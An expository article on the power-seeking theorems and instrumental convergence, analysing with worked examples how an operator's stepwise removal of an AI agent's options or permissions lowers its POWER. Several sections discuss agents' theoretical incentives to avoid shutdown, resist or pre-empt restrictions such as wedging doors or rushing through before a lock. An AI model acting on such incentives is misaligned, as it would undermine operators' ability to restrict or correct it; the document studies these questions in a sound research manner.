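# Power-seeking theorems and the stepwise removal of an AI agent's options

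## Agents, options and gradual restriction

The power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about agents that choose actions to maximize their reward. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved the central ones. It showed that, in environments with certain symmetries, most goals make it optimal for an agent to keep a range of options available. When the agent maximizes its long-run average reward, most goals in many such environments also make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

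Readers have mostly taken these results as an argument about off-switches. But the operator of an AI agent can also restrict it gradually, by revoking a password or withdrawing a tool, seeing how things go, and withdrawing another the next week. After each step the agent keeps running but can do somewhat less. It is not obvious what the theorems imply for this slower procedure, and a small example helps show why.

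Suppose a robot is in a corridor with ten rooms. It can enter any one of them but can never leave it, so each room represents a lasting outcome. Before the robot enters a room, its operator locks the doors one at a time until only one is unlocked. How much does the robot lose with each lock, and does its goal ever give it a reason to stop the operator?

An *option* is a sequence of future states that the agent can bring about by acting in some way. A *removal* is a change by the operator that leaves the agent unable to bring about some outcome it could bring about before. A *permission* is a tool, right or access that the agent needs for one or more options, and is distinct from the options themselves. If one key card opens three rooms, cancelling it removes three outcomes, but if it opens only the side door of a room whose main door is open, cancelling it removes none. *Resistance* is any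 act by which the agent prevents or delays a removal that would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

### Where the worry comes from

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", or tendencies that are present unless explicitly counteracted. One of these is self-protection, which Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, illustrated with a chess-playing robot. The robot ranks futures by the chess it plays in them. It can play no more chess once unplugged, so it ranks any act that allows the unplugging very low and an act that prevents it higher. A goal and some ability to foresee consequences are enough to make the robot protect itself, even without a survival instinct.

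In the same talk, Omohundro also imagined designers who leave a system running but deny it access to its own machine code to keep it from improving itself. He predicted that the system would try to work around the barrier if self-modification served its goals, but he did not work out how strong the incentive would be.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, put the idea in the form that most later work cites, the *instrumental convergence thesis*. It holds that some intermediate goals would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His first example is self-preservation, which helps only if the agent's final goal extends some way into the future. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because nobody would say that people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, although doing so serves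 many of their ends.

The thesis leaves "a wide range" undefined, and later authors have tried to define it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow supposed that an agent's desires are randomly selected and used decision theory to work out which choices would then tend to be rational. He found a bias towards preserving one's desires, as Bostrom had conjectured, and another towards choices that leave less to chance. Turner and colleagues instead counted, in a precisely defined sense, the goals for which an action is optimal.

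Most earlier formal work had studied a single switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a 1951 radio address in which Alan Turing imagined people keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Its model has one robot, one human and one switch. The robot can bypass the human and act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to press the switch or let the plan go ahead. A robot that takes its reward function for granted has an incentive to disable the switch unless the human is perfectly rational. A robot that is unsure what the human values, and treats a press of the switch as evidence about those values, does better by leaving the switch alone, as long as the human is not too irrational. The paper also summarises earlier work by Soares and colleagues (2015), who looked for a way to alter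 a given utility function so that the agent would accept shutdown and otherwise behave as before. At best, their approach made the agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

### The corridor as a Markov decision process

The theorems concern *Markov decision processes*, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. At each step, the world is in some *state*, a complete description of the situation, such as "in the corridor" or "in room 7". The agent picks an *action*, and a *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, not on how the agent got there. In the corridor they are all 0 or 1, because a robot that chooses to enter room 7 always ends up there. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

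A *reward function* assigns a number to each state and represents the agent's goal. The *discount rate*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward is multiplied by γ once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its weight, and at γ = 0.99 about 90%, so an agent with γ near 1 is patient. Each of the ten rooms is a *terminal state*, meaning a state that the agent can never leave.

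The value of a plan can now be written down. A robot that enters room *i* collects the corridor's reward once and the room's reward at every step after that, which comes to

R(corridor) + γ/(1 − γ) × R(room *i*).

At γ = 0.9 the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 9. If the corridor gives no reward, a room that gives a reward of 1 per step has a value of 9, and a room that gives 0.5 per step has a value of 4.5. The optimal policy is to enter the room with the highest reward.

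Turner and colleagues describe each option by its *visit distribution*, a list of the discounted number of steps the agent will spend in each state. For the plan "enter room 7", the list has a 1 for the corridor, γ/(1 − γ) for room 7 and 0 for everything else. Multiplying each entry by its state's reward and adding the results gives the value above. The robot has ten such lists, and so ten options, in the corridor, one for each room, but only one option once it is inside a room.

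The theorems depend on describing options this way, without mentioning any particular goal. Turner and colleagues hold the states, actions and transitions fixed and vary the reward function to ask what would be optimal under most reward functions. Their measure of a state's power, written POWER, is roughly the best value the agent can achieve from that state, averaged over many reward functions.

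Models of this kind often represent shutdown as a terminal state too, in which a robot's only option is to stay off. A robot in a corridor with one unlocked door also has only one option. By this count, the last of the nine removals leaves the robot with as few options as shutting it down would, even though it is still running and may be doing something useful in the room its operator left open.

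### Three ways to model a locked door

There are at least three ways to put the operator's lock into the mathematics, and the theorems apply directly to only one of them.

In the *state model*, the locks are part of the state. "In the corridor with ten rooms open" and "in the corridor with nine rooms open" are different states of one unchanging process, and a removal is a move from the first to the second. If the robot can also wedge a door so that it will not lock, then doing nothing leads to the state with nine open rooms, while wedging the door leads to a state that still has ten. Turner and colleagues define this kind of comparison: one action seeks more power than another in the same process if the states it leads to have more power on average.

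The *rule-change model* leaves the locks out of the state and represents a new lock by replacing the transition function. The action "enter room 4" takes the robot into room 4 under the old rules and into room 5 under the new ones. One can calculate the robot's power under each set of rules and subtract. However, no action under the old rules leads to the new ones, so the definition of power-seeking, which compares actions, cannot be applied to the change. A policy that is optimal under the old rules also does not account for the change, because the old decision process does not include it.

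A modeller can include a rule change in the state model by adding the locks to the state and specifying when the operator will turn them. This makes the operator part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this matters. When they replaced the human's decision with a fixed chance of pressing the switch, unrelated to the quality of the robot's plan, the robot never did better by waiting for the human than by taking the better of its other two options. Likewise, in a process with a fixed and known reward function, a locked door removes the robot's access to a room but gives the robot no information about what it should be doing.

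In the *override model*, something can change the action the policy selects before the agent carries it out, while the doors stay open and the rules stay the same. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) formalises this by adding an action-selection function to the Markov decision process. This function takes the policy and the current state and returns the probability that each action occurs. To forbid some actions, it sets their probability to zero and scales up the rest. If room 4 is forbidden, an agent whose policy selects rooms 4 and 7 with equal probability will always enter room 7. Whether a trained agent learns to evade such overrides depends on its learning algorithm.

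Forbidding an action does not always remove an option, either. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) gives two rules for an agent learning to navigate a four-by-four grid. One rule forbids two moves to the right in a row. The agent can still try every action in every cell, because it can reach each cell by more than one route, so it can still learn the policy that would be best without the rule. The other rule allows a move to the right only immediately after two moves up. This prevents the agent from ever moving right in the lower two rows, and it may end up with an inferior policy. An operator therefore could not measure the agent's loss by counting restrictions.

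### What a series of removals adds

An off-switch takes away every room at once. Any robot whose goal gives it something to do in those rooms loses a lot, and a model with one switch can treat that loss as a single quantity. When the rooms are locked one at a time, the losses differ in size. A robot whose reward function ranks room 7 highest loses nothing when room 4 is locked, but when room 7 is locked it loses the difference in reward between its best room and its second best. If wedging a door open takes time or effort, it isn't worth doing to prevent a small enough loss. So it matters how large each loss is, and whether the losses grow or shrink as fewer rooms remain.

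When options are removed in stages, the agent can also anticipate later removals. Nothing further can happen to the robot's plans once it has been switched off, but after the first lock, eight more are still to come, and one of them may be on room 7. If stopping the first lock would stop the rest, the robot could have a reason to stop it even if that lock alone would do its plans no harm. It might also hurry into room 7 while the door is open, which wouldn't interfere with any lock but would defeat the purpose of locking the doors in stages.

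Some removals can be reversed. An operator can unlock a door, whereas an agent cannot, by definition, leave a terminal state. Turner and colleagues prove that if a patient agent can move between two states in a single step, in either direction, its power differs little between them. This result applies to a reversible removal only if the agent itself can make the return trip. If only the operator can unlock the door, no policy the agent follows can bring about the unlocking, and how much power the agent loses depends on how likely the operator is to unlock it.

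An agent can permanently lose options without being worse off by its own goal. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Turner described an environment shaped like a branching tree, in which the agent is always moving and every move closes off some options. Similarly, the robot in the corridor gives up the other nine rooms when it enters any one of them. If the robot picks the room, the ones it gives up are no better for its goal. The operator, however, locks rooms in an order that may have nothing to do with that goal.

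### Three claims to keep apart

Discussions of power-seeking can easily run together three claims that need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that removing an option lowers the agent's power. It concerns an environment and a distribution of possible goals, and one can check it by calculation without building an agent.

Whether an agent has a reason to resist the removal of its options depends on its reward function and on whether it can do anything to stop the removal. The robot that ranks room 7 highest loses power, as measured across many goals, when the operator locks room 4, but the lock alone gives it no reason to act. The action that leads to more power is also not always the better choice. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which that action is optimal with probability only one third when rewards are drawn uniformly at random.

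Turner and colleagues do not make the strongest claim, that a real system will resist losing its options. They caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that in many real tasks the agent cannot observe the full state, and they say that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They expect their main conclusions to carry over to less idealised settings, but this is a conjecture. Testing it requires evidence about the policies that training produces, including whether a trained system represents the coming removal of its options at all.

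## How the theorems measure power and what they prove

Calculating how much power an agent loses when its operator removes an option requires an exact definition of power. The theorems of Turner and colleagues show that one of two states, or one of two actions, ranks above the other for "most" reward functions. "Most" has a technical meaning here that is weaker than the everyday one.

The running example has eight states. From a start state, the agent can go into a west room, an east room or Off, a terminal state that represents shutdown. Each room has an entrance (W0 or E0), which the agent passes through once, and two inner states, which it can move between forever. In the east room, the agent can also stay in either inner state, E1 or E2. In the west room, it can stay in W1 but not in W2, so each visit to W2 lasts one step. The agent cannot leave a room once it has entered.

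### Options worth having

Written as a formula, the visit distribution of a policy that the agent follows from a state *s* is

f(γ) = Σ γᵗ × (probability of being in each state at step *t*), for *t* = 0, 1, 2, …

The entries always add up to 1/(1 − γ). F(*s*) is the set of all visit distributions available from *s*. F(Off) has one member, which puts the whole 1/(1 − γ) on Off. F(W1) has two members, because the agent can stay in W1 or alternate between W1 and W2. F(E1) has three, because the agent can stay in E1, move to E2 and stay there, or alternate between E1 and E2.

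The power-seeking theorems assume that the agent's total reward is a sum in which each step's reward depends only on the state at that step. Otherwise, multiplying visits by rewards would not give the value of a plan. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists this assumption as a limitation because it is fairly specific about the agent's goals. A goal such as "visit room 3 and later room 7" fits the model only if the state records where the robot has been.

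Turner and colleagues call an option *non-dominated* if some reward function, at some discount rate, makes it strictly better than every other option from the same state. Otherwise, the option is *dominated*. Alternating between E1 and E2 is dominated because the agent does better by going to the state with the higher reward and staying there. If the rewards are equal, alternating only ties with staying put. Alternating between W1 and W2 is non-dominated because the agent cannot stay in W2, so when W2 has the higher reward, it does best by returning there every second step.

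Ignoring the dominated options doesn't change the best achievable value from a state under any reward function. So an operator who stopped the agent from alternating between E1 and E2 and changed nothing else would remove an option in the formal sense without making any goal harder to achieve.

Whether an option is non-dominated does not depend on the agent's patience. Turner and colleagues show that for any reward function and discount rate γ between 0 and 1, one can construct another reward function that has the same optimal policies at a different discount rate. An option that is uniquely best for some goal at γ = 0.5 is therefore also uniquely best for some goal at γ = 0.99.

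### How often an action is optimal

The *optimality probability* of an action in a state is the probability that at least one optimal policy takes that action there when the reward function is drawn at random from a given distribution. Suppose the rewards of the ten rooms in the corridor are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Each room is equally likely to have the highest reward, so entering room 7 has an optimality probability of 1/10. When rewards tie, several actions can be optimal at once, so the probabilities can add up to more than 1.

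This probability depends on the discount rate. At γ = 0 the agent considers only the next state's reward, so if all eight states in the example have independent rewards from the same distribution, going west and going east are equally likely to be optimal, even though the east room has more options. The probability also depends on the distribution over goals. If the agent's goal is certain to be "reward 1 in W0 and 0 everywhere else", going west has an optimality probability of 1.

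### The POWER formula

Optimality probability measures how often an action is best, and POWER measures how well the agent can do on average. The two can differ, as the earlier counterexample shows.

The starting point for POWER is the *average optimal value* of a state. For each reward function, one finds the best value the agent can achieve from the state, and then averages over the distribution of reward functions. Turner and colleagues identify two problems with using this average directly:

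- The agent collects the present state's reward at step 0 whatever it does, so that reward reflects no control over the future.
- The total grows without limit as γ approaches 1. A constant reward of 1 per step has a value of 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

Their definition corrects both:

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over *R* of [V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

V\*(*s*, γ) is the best value achievable from *s* under the reward function *R*. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward at step 0. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes the weights add up to 1.

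POWER is therefore a weighted average of reward per step, starting from the next step, for an agent that always follows the best policy for its goal. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER. The definition requires a distribution with bounded rewards. Because POWER changes continuously with γ, taking limits extends it to γ = 0 and γ = 1.

The subtraction removes only one step's reward, so if the agent stays in *s*, the rewards it collects there later still count. This matters for shutdown, as the example shows when every state has an independent reward, uniform between 0 and 1.

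Suppose Off has reward *c*. The agent collects *c* at every step, for a value of c/(1 − γ). Subtracting the first *c* leaves γc/(1 − γ), and rescaling gives *c*. The average of *c* is 1/2, so Off has a POWER of 1/2.

Now suppose E1 and E2 have rewards *a* and *b*, and the agent starts in E1. It stays if *a* is higher and moves if *b* is higher, so it collects the larger reward from the next step on. The chance that both rewards are below *x* is x², so the larger one averages 2/3. E1 therefore has a POWER of 2/3 at every discount rate.

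From W1, the agent can collect the larger of the two inner rewards at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on. At even-numbered steps it is back in W1 whichever reward is larger. The formula gives

POWER(W1, γ) = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ),

which is about 0.59 at γ = 0.9 and approaches 7/12, or about 0.58, as γ approaches 1. W1 has more POWER than Off but less than E1, because the agent can visit W2 but cannot stay there.

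Off has nonzero POWER, even though the agent has no choices left there, because the model gives a terminal state a reward like any other state. POWER figures are mainly useful for comparison. For example, a second place to settle raises the figure from 1/2 to 2/3. A state's POWER is at most the average, over reward functions, of the highest reward in the whole environment. This limit is 8/9 for eight independent uniform rewards. A state reaches the limit if the agent can move from it to any state in one step and stay there.

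The formula credits the agent with whatever the best policy could achieve, including policies that no practical agent would find.

Turner and colleagues compare POWER with an older measure called *empowerment*. In a deterministic environment, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of observations the agent can bring about within *n* steps. The result depends on the choice of *n*, and in one small environment it keeps changing with whether *n* is even or odd. Empowerment can also fail to reflect control over the order of events. In another example, it gives two states the same score although only one of them lets the agent choose an intermediate state and a later state independently. POWER ranks that state higher when rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution.

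### What "most" means

The figures 1/2 and 2/3 depend on the uniform distribution. If the agent's goal is certain to be "reward 1 in Off and 0 everywhere else", Off has a POWER of 1 and E1 has a POWER of 0. To reach conclusions that do not depend on one distribution, Turner and colleagues compare each goal with rearranged versions of itself.

The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of reward functions produced by assigning its list of numbers to the states in every possible way. With eight different numbers and eight states, an orbit has 40,320 members. A distribution over reward functions also has an orbit, and each member comes from applying one rearrangement to every reward function in the distribution. If the rewards are independent and identically distributed, rearranging them leaves the distribution unchanged, so the orbit has one member.

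One quantity is at least as large as another for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions make the first quantity larger as make it smaller, ignoring ties.

The technical sense of "most" can be weak. For example, suppose a reward is 1 in a single state and 0 in the other seven. Its orbit has eight members, one for each place the 1 can go. E1 has more POWER than Off in two of them, when the 1 is in E1 or E2. Off has more in one, when the 1 is in Off. In the other five, both have a POWER of 0. In the technical sense, "most" goals therefore give E1 at least as much POWER as Off, although only a quarter give it strictly more. The definition is also satisfied when E1 is compared with W1, where each has more POWER in two members and they tie in four.

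When the eight rewards are all different, E1 has more POWER than Off unless Off has the highest reward of the three states E1, E2 and Off. E1 therefore has more POWER for two thirds of the orbit, or 26,880 reward functions.

These comparisons hold for one pair of states at a time. Turner and colleagues point out that the reward functions giving W1 more POWER than Off need not be the ones giving E1 more POWER than W1, so the two results together do not show that, for most goals, E1 has more POWER than W1 and W1 has more than Off.

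### Why the larger set cannot lose the count

The proof pairs each goal that favours the smaller set of options with a different goal that favours the larger one. Swapping the labels of W1 and E1, and of W2 and E2, turns the two options available from W1 into two of the three available from E1. In the paper's terms, F(E1) *contains a copy* of F(W1). Each state must either swap labels with one other state or keep its own, so that relabelling twice restores the original labels.

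Suppose a reward function *R* makes W1 the more valuable state, and let *R′* be the reward function after the exchange. Then

best from E1 under *R′* ≥ best from W1 under *R* > best from E1 under *R* ≥ best from W1 under *R′*.

The first inequality holds because the agent at E1 can follow the relabelled version of any plan from W1 and collect the same rewards. The second is the assumption about *R*. The third follows from the first argument with *R* and *R′* swapped, because a second exchange turns *R′* back into *R*. So E1 is the more valuable state under *R′*.

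The exchange never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so each reward function that favours W1 is paired with a different one that favours E1. At least as many reward functions therefore favour E1 as favour W1. The same argument applies to POWER under a distribution of reward functions, with averages in place of single values.

### Results that hold at every discount rate

Proposition 6.6 compares the POWER of two states, *s* and *s′*. If F(*s*) contains a copy of the non-dominated options from *s′*, then *s* has at least as much POWER as *s′* for most distributions of bounded rewards, at every γ from 0 to 1. If *s* also has a non-dominated option outside that copy, then for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, it is false that *s′* has at least as much POWER as *s* for most of these distributions. E1 satisfies both conditions relative to W1, since no option from W1 corresponds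 to moving to E2 and staying there. W1 and E1 each satisfy them relative to Off.

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, *a* and *a′*, available in the same state. Its main condition is that the options beginning with *a* contain a copy of the options beginning with *a′*. Each of its two conclusions needs a further condition:

- If the agent can never return to the present state after taking *a′*, then *a* leads to states with at least as much POWER on average, for most distributions of bounded rewards.
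- If no other action gives the agent access to the states it could reach after *a* or *a′*, then *a* is at least as likely to be optimal as *a′*, for most reward distributions.

Both conclusions hold at every discount rate. As with states, the reverse statements fail for γ strictly between 0 and 1 if *a* offers a non-dominated option outside the copy. In the example, going east meets all these conditions relative to going west.

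The pairing argument needs the condition about other actions because exchanging the rewards of the two rooms must not change the value of the agent's remaining alternatives. If a third action also led into the east room, the exchange could raise that action's value enough to make it optimal, and the goal that favoured going west would then have no partner favouring going east.

Copies must also match step for step. An agent that chooses Off reaches its final state after one step, but an agent that chooses the east room spends a step in E0 before reaching E1. The visit distribution for Off therefore puts all its later weight on one state, while the one for the east room splits that weight between E0 and E1. Relabelling the states cannot turn one into the other, so Proposition 6.9 does not cover the choice between the east room and shutdown.

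Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates the theorems for philosophers and does apply the every-discount-rate result to this choice. A count shows that it fails there. Take a reward function that gives 1 in six states and 0 in the other two. Its orbit has 28 members, one for each way of placing the two zeros. For any γ strictly between 0 and 1:

- Off is optimal and going east is not in seven cases. In six of them, E0 has a zero and Off does not. In the seventh, E1 and E2 both have zeros.
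- Going east is optimal and Off is not in six cases, those in which Off has a zero and E0 does not.
- In the remaining 15 cases, both choices are optimal or neither is.

Shutdown comes out ahead by seven cases to six, and the reward in E0 determines this result. If the agent instead maximises long-run average reward, a single step in E0 no longer affects the comparison. Off is then strictly better only when E1 and E2 both have zero reward, while going east is strictly better in all seven cases where Off has zero reward.

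### Results that hold only for average reward

When an agent maximises average reward, the value of its policy depends only on the long-run share of time it spends in each state. A list of these shares is called a *recurrent state distribution*. Formally, it is the limit of (1 − γ)f(γ) as γ approaches 1. The robot in the corridor has ten of them, one for staying in each room. The agent at the start of the eight-state example has six, one for settling in each of W1, E1, E2 and Off, and one for alternating forever inside each of the two rooms.

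Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of these long-run outcomes, *D* and *D′*, available from the same state. If *D* contains a copy of *D′*, and the agent's other non-dominated outcomes involve none of the states in *D* or *D′*, then for most reward distributions *D* is at least as likely as *D′* to contain an average-optimal outcome. If *D* also has a non-dominated outcome outside the copy, the reverse statement fails. Because the theorem doesn't depend on how the agent reaches these outcomes, it applies to many environments that lack the step-for-step copies used in Proposition 6.9. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent moves among three similar rooms, and its long-run outcomes divide into three matching sets.

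Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single state in which the agent can stay forever. Suppose the agent can reach at least two such states and settle in either. Then, for most reward distributions, some other long-run outcome is at least as likely to be average-optimal as settling in that particular state. If there is a third state in which the agent can settle, the reverse statement fails. The corollary concerns where the agent ends up and does not rule out visits along the way. A robot that can idle in the middle of a room will tend not to idle there forever, but it may well pass through.

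Shutdown is different because it is usually a terminal state in these models, so an agent that enters it has also settled there. If average-optimal policies tend to settle elsewhere, they must tend to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a position in the video game Pac-Man where moving left leads immediately to a "game over" state, while the other directions leave thousands of long-run outcomes available. They keep the game's rules but replace its scoring with arbitrary reward functions. Most of these functions make it average-optimal not to go left, even though most look nothing like the real score.

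The restriction to average reward is easy to leave out of a summary. Turner and colleagues include it in their abstract, where the phrase "when maximizing average reward" qualifies the claim about terminal states. Turner's 2022 dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, omits it from the statement that "most reward functions have optimal policies which avoid deactivation".

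The difference often disappears for a very patient agent. If a reward function has one long-run outcome that is strictly better than all the others, an agent with γ close enough to 1 will choose it. The reward function with six ones and two zeros is an exception because many of its outcomes tie, so a single step can break the tie. Turner and colleagues prove that if an action leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1, it also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They leave the corresponding result for optimality probability to future work.

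Under Corollary 6.14, most goals favour having many final outcomes over having one, whatever those outcomes are. The result therefore applies equally to room 7 in the corridor. If the ten rooms have different rewards, nine tenths of the rearrangements make some other room the best, so most goals "avoid" room 7 in the same sense in which they avoid shutdown.

Thorstad builds an objection on this by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of states, called Dreamland, which the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state stands for some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the counting argument implies that most reward functions make it optimal to enter. One might reply that a sophisticated agent would regard these states as much the same and value them alike. Thorstad argues that the number of available states would then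 be a poor guide to what the agent will do, which raises the same doubt about the original shutdown argument. The theorem remains mathematically valid, but the objection shows that any application depends on how the modeller divides the world into states and whether the agent's goal is likely to distinguish between them. For an operator who removes options gradually, the number of options left is informative only if they differ in ways plausibly relevant to the agent's goals.

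### What the proofs leave open

Counting rearranged reward functions gives each one equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely than others in practice, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to specify one that does not reward harmful power-seeking.

Thorstad gives the example of someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those values produces someone who prefers robbing her, but this does not show that the original person came close to being a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options multiplies the rearrangements that favour a crime without making a crime any more likely. The theorems do not model how a system acquires its goals, so evidence about that process is needed to move from a count of goals to the probability that a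 particular system has one of them.

The results also do not establish how strong the incentives are. Turner and colleagues ask whether the incentive is stronger in an environment where a million different relabellings satisfy Theorem 6.13 than in one where only a single relabelling does. They expect stronger incentives in more complex environments, but they do not prove this.

POWER describes what one agent can achieve for its own goals and does not measure its power over other agents. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but write that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why POWER-seeking policies disempower others.

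The proofs assume a finite Markov decision process, an agent that always knows which state it is in, and an exactly optimal policy. Irregular randomness can prevent two sets of outcomes from matching exactly, and Turner and colleagues leave "almost similar" sets to later work. Turner has since extended the results to a wider range of decision-making procedures. The original paper's caveats about partially observable tasks, learned policies and superintelligent agents apply to every result in this section.

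## How much power each removal costs

When the operator locks one of ten doors, the robot in the corridor has nine rooms left to choose from. Restrictions like this vary in how much they lower the robot's POWER. Some have no effect, and under simple assumptions the ninth lock lowers it about eighteen times as much as the first.

### When a removal lowers POWER

Suppose a removal leaves the agent with a subset of its earlier options. If the agent always follows the best policy for its goal, the removal cannot improve its performance on any goal, because the agent could already have chosen anything it can still choose. POWER averages that performance over goals, so it cannot rise either.

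POWER falls only if the agent does worse on some goals and the distribution gives those goals a positive probability. When the operator removes a single option, the agent does worse on exactly the goals for which that option was uniquely best. If the option only tied for best, the agent switches to an equally good one.

Removing a dominated option does not change POWER. Removing a non-dominated option always lowers POWER if the reward distribution is broad, meaning that any combination of rewards within some range can occur. This follows from a proof by Turner and colleagues that, under such a distribution, every non-dominated option has a positive probability of being uniquely best. Under a narrow distribution, removing a non-dominated option may not lower POWER. For example, if the agent's goal is certain to be "reward 1 in room 7 and 0 everywhere else", the corridor has a POWER of 1 both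 before and after the operator locks room 4.

Whether an option is dominated also depends on what else the agent can do. In the eight-state example, alternating between E1 and E2 is dominated at the start, so the operator could remove it then without reducing POWER. If the operator instead first stops the agent from staying in E2 but still lets it pass through, the POWER of E1 drops from 2/3 to 7/12, assuming independent uniform rewards and an agent that maximises average reward. Alternating is now the best plan for every goal that gives E2 the higher reward, so removing it as well reduces the POWER of E1 by another 1/12.

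### The cost of each lock

Suppose the rewards of the ten rooms are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the robot maximises average reward. With *n* rooms open, the corridor's POWER is the average of the highest of *n* rewards. The chance that all *n* rewards are below *x* is xⁿ, so this average is

∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = n/(n + 1).

The formula gives 1/2 for one room, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three, which match the values Turner and colleagues calculate in their small examples. In the corridor, the formula holds at every discount rate because every room is one step away. If some rooms were further away than others, it would hold only for average reward.

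Locking one of *n* open rooms therefore costs

n/(n + 1) − (n − 1)/n = 1/(n(n + 1)).

Locking one of *n* rooms reduces the agent's power by 1/*n* × 1/(*n* + 1). The first factor is the fraction of goals that rank the locked room highest, which are the only goals affected. An agent with one of these goals has to settle for its second-best room, and the second factor is the average gap between the best and second-best of *n* uniform rewards.

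| Rooms open before the lock | POWER before | Cost of the lock | Share of goals that lose | Average loss for those goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.009 | 1 in 10 | 0.091 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.018 | 1 in 7 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.033 | 1 in 5 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.083 | 1 in 3 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 1 in 2 | 0.333 |

As rooms run out, each lock affects a larger share of goals and hinders each of them more. The first five locks together reduce power by 0.076, while the ninth alone reduces it by 0.167.

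Locking all nine doors one at a time reduces the robot's POWER by 0.409. This total depends only on the robot's POWER at the start and end, so locking all nine at once would cause the same loss. Switching the robot off would too, because a single terminal state has a POWER of 1/2, the same as a corridor with one open room.

The distribution of goals determines how much the loss of POWER grows from one lock to the next. Suppose that each goal gives a reward of 1 in exactly one of the ten rooms and 0 in the others, and that every room is equally likely to be the good one. POWER is then n/10, and every lock lowers it by 0.1. If each goal instead gives 0 in one room and 1 in the other nine, the first eight locks don't lower POWER at all, because two open rooms always include a good one, and the ninth lowers it by 0.1. An operator who doesn't know how many rooms would satisfy the agent's goal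 therefore cannot assume that the early locks have little effect on POWER.

These figures also assume that the operator chooses which room to lock without considering the robot's goal. With uniform rewards, if the operator always locked the robot's favourite remaining room, the robot would lose 1/11 on average each time, so the losses would not grow. If the operator always locked its least favourite room, the robot would lose nothing.

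Finally, the calculation assumes that the robot finds its best room. A robot that enters a room at random can benefit from a removal. If its three rooms have rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, its average reward is 0.5. If the operator locks the worst room, the average rises to 0.7.

Turner and colleagues define a version of POWER for limited agents, which replaces the best policy for each goal with the policy the agent would actually follow. Their example has five final states. Two of them are hard to find because only one action leads to each, and the number of possible actions has ten billion zeros. With uniform rewards, an ideal agent has a POWER of 5/6, while an agent that knows how to reach only the other three states has a POWER of 3/4. Removing the two hard-to-find states would lower the ideal agent's POWER by 1/12 and leave the limited agent's unchanged.

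### Why the same removal costs more later

With independent uniform rewards, each lock reduces the robot's power more than the one before. For any distribution of goals, removing a given outcome later, when the agent has fewer alternatives, reduces its power at least as much as removing it earlier. Mathematicians call this property *submodularity*. It is a form of diminishing returns, since an extra room adds less power when the robot already has many.

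Turner and colleagues do not list this among their theorems, but it follows quickly from their definition of POWER. Take one reward function *R* and one room *x*, and let *m* be the highest reward among the other open rooms. Locking *x* costs the agent

max(0, R(x) − m).

Locking other rooms first can lower *m* but never raise it, so the loss from locking *x* either stays the same or grows. This is true for every reward function and therefore for the average. The proof does not require the rewards to be independent, and it also works if *x* is a visit distribution rather than a room.

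Submodularity implies that removing an outcome later takes away at least as much power as removing it earlier. It does not imply that each removal in a series takes away more than the previous one. Suppose the goal is known, and rooms 1, 2 and 3 have rewards of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. If the operator locks room 1 and then room 2, the agent loses 0.6 and then 0.1. If the operator locks room 2 first, the agent loses nothing, but it then loses 0.7 when the operator locks room 1. Locking room 1 takes away more when it happens second, as the proof requires, even though the losses shrink in the original order.

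If the distribution treats all the rooms alike, the losses never shrink from one removal to the next. The size of a loss then doesn't depend on which room the operator removes, so comparing the same room at two times is as good as comparing two different rooms. When the rooms differ, the operator can change the order of removal to replace one large loss with several smaller ones, but the total stays the same.

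### Permissions that are useful only together

In practice, an operator usually withdraws permissions rather than outcomes, and submodularity can fail for permissions. Suppose one room is always open and another has a door that needs both a key card and a code. With both permissions, the robot has a POWER of 2/3. Cancelling either one lowers its POWER by 1/6, to 1/2, and cancelling the other afterwards has no further effect. Removing a permission later therefore lowers POWER less than removing it earlier, which is the opposite of what happens with rooms.

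The proof does not carry over because it assumes that the later removal takes away the same outcome it would have taken away earlier. Here, the robot lost the room as soon as it lost either permission. The same happens to a software agent that reads invoices in an inbox and pays them through a payment system. Withdrawing either tool stops the payments, so withdrawing the other later has no further effect on them.

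If either the card or the code were enough to open the door, cancelling one of them would not reduce the agent's power, and then cancelling the other would reduce it by 1/6. In general, submodularity holds for permissions whenever each room needs only one permission, even if any of several would do. Each permission is then worth as much as the best room it opens, and the proof for rooms applies again.

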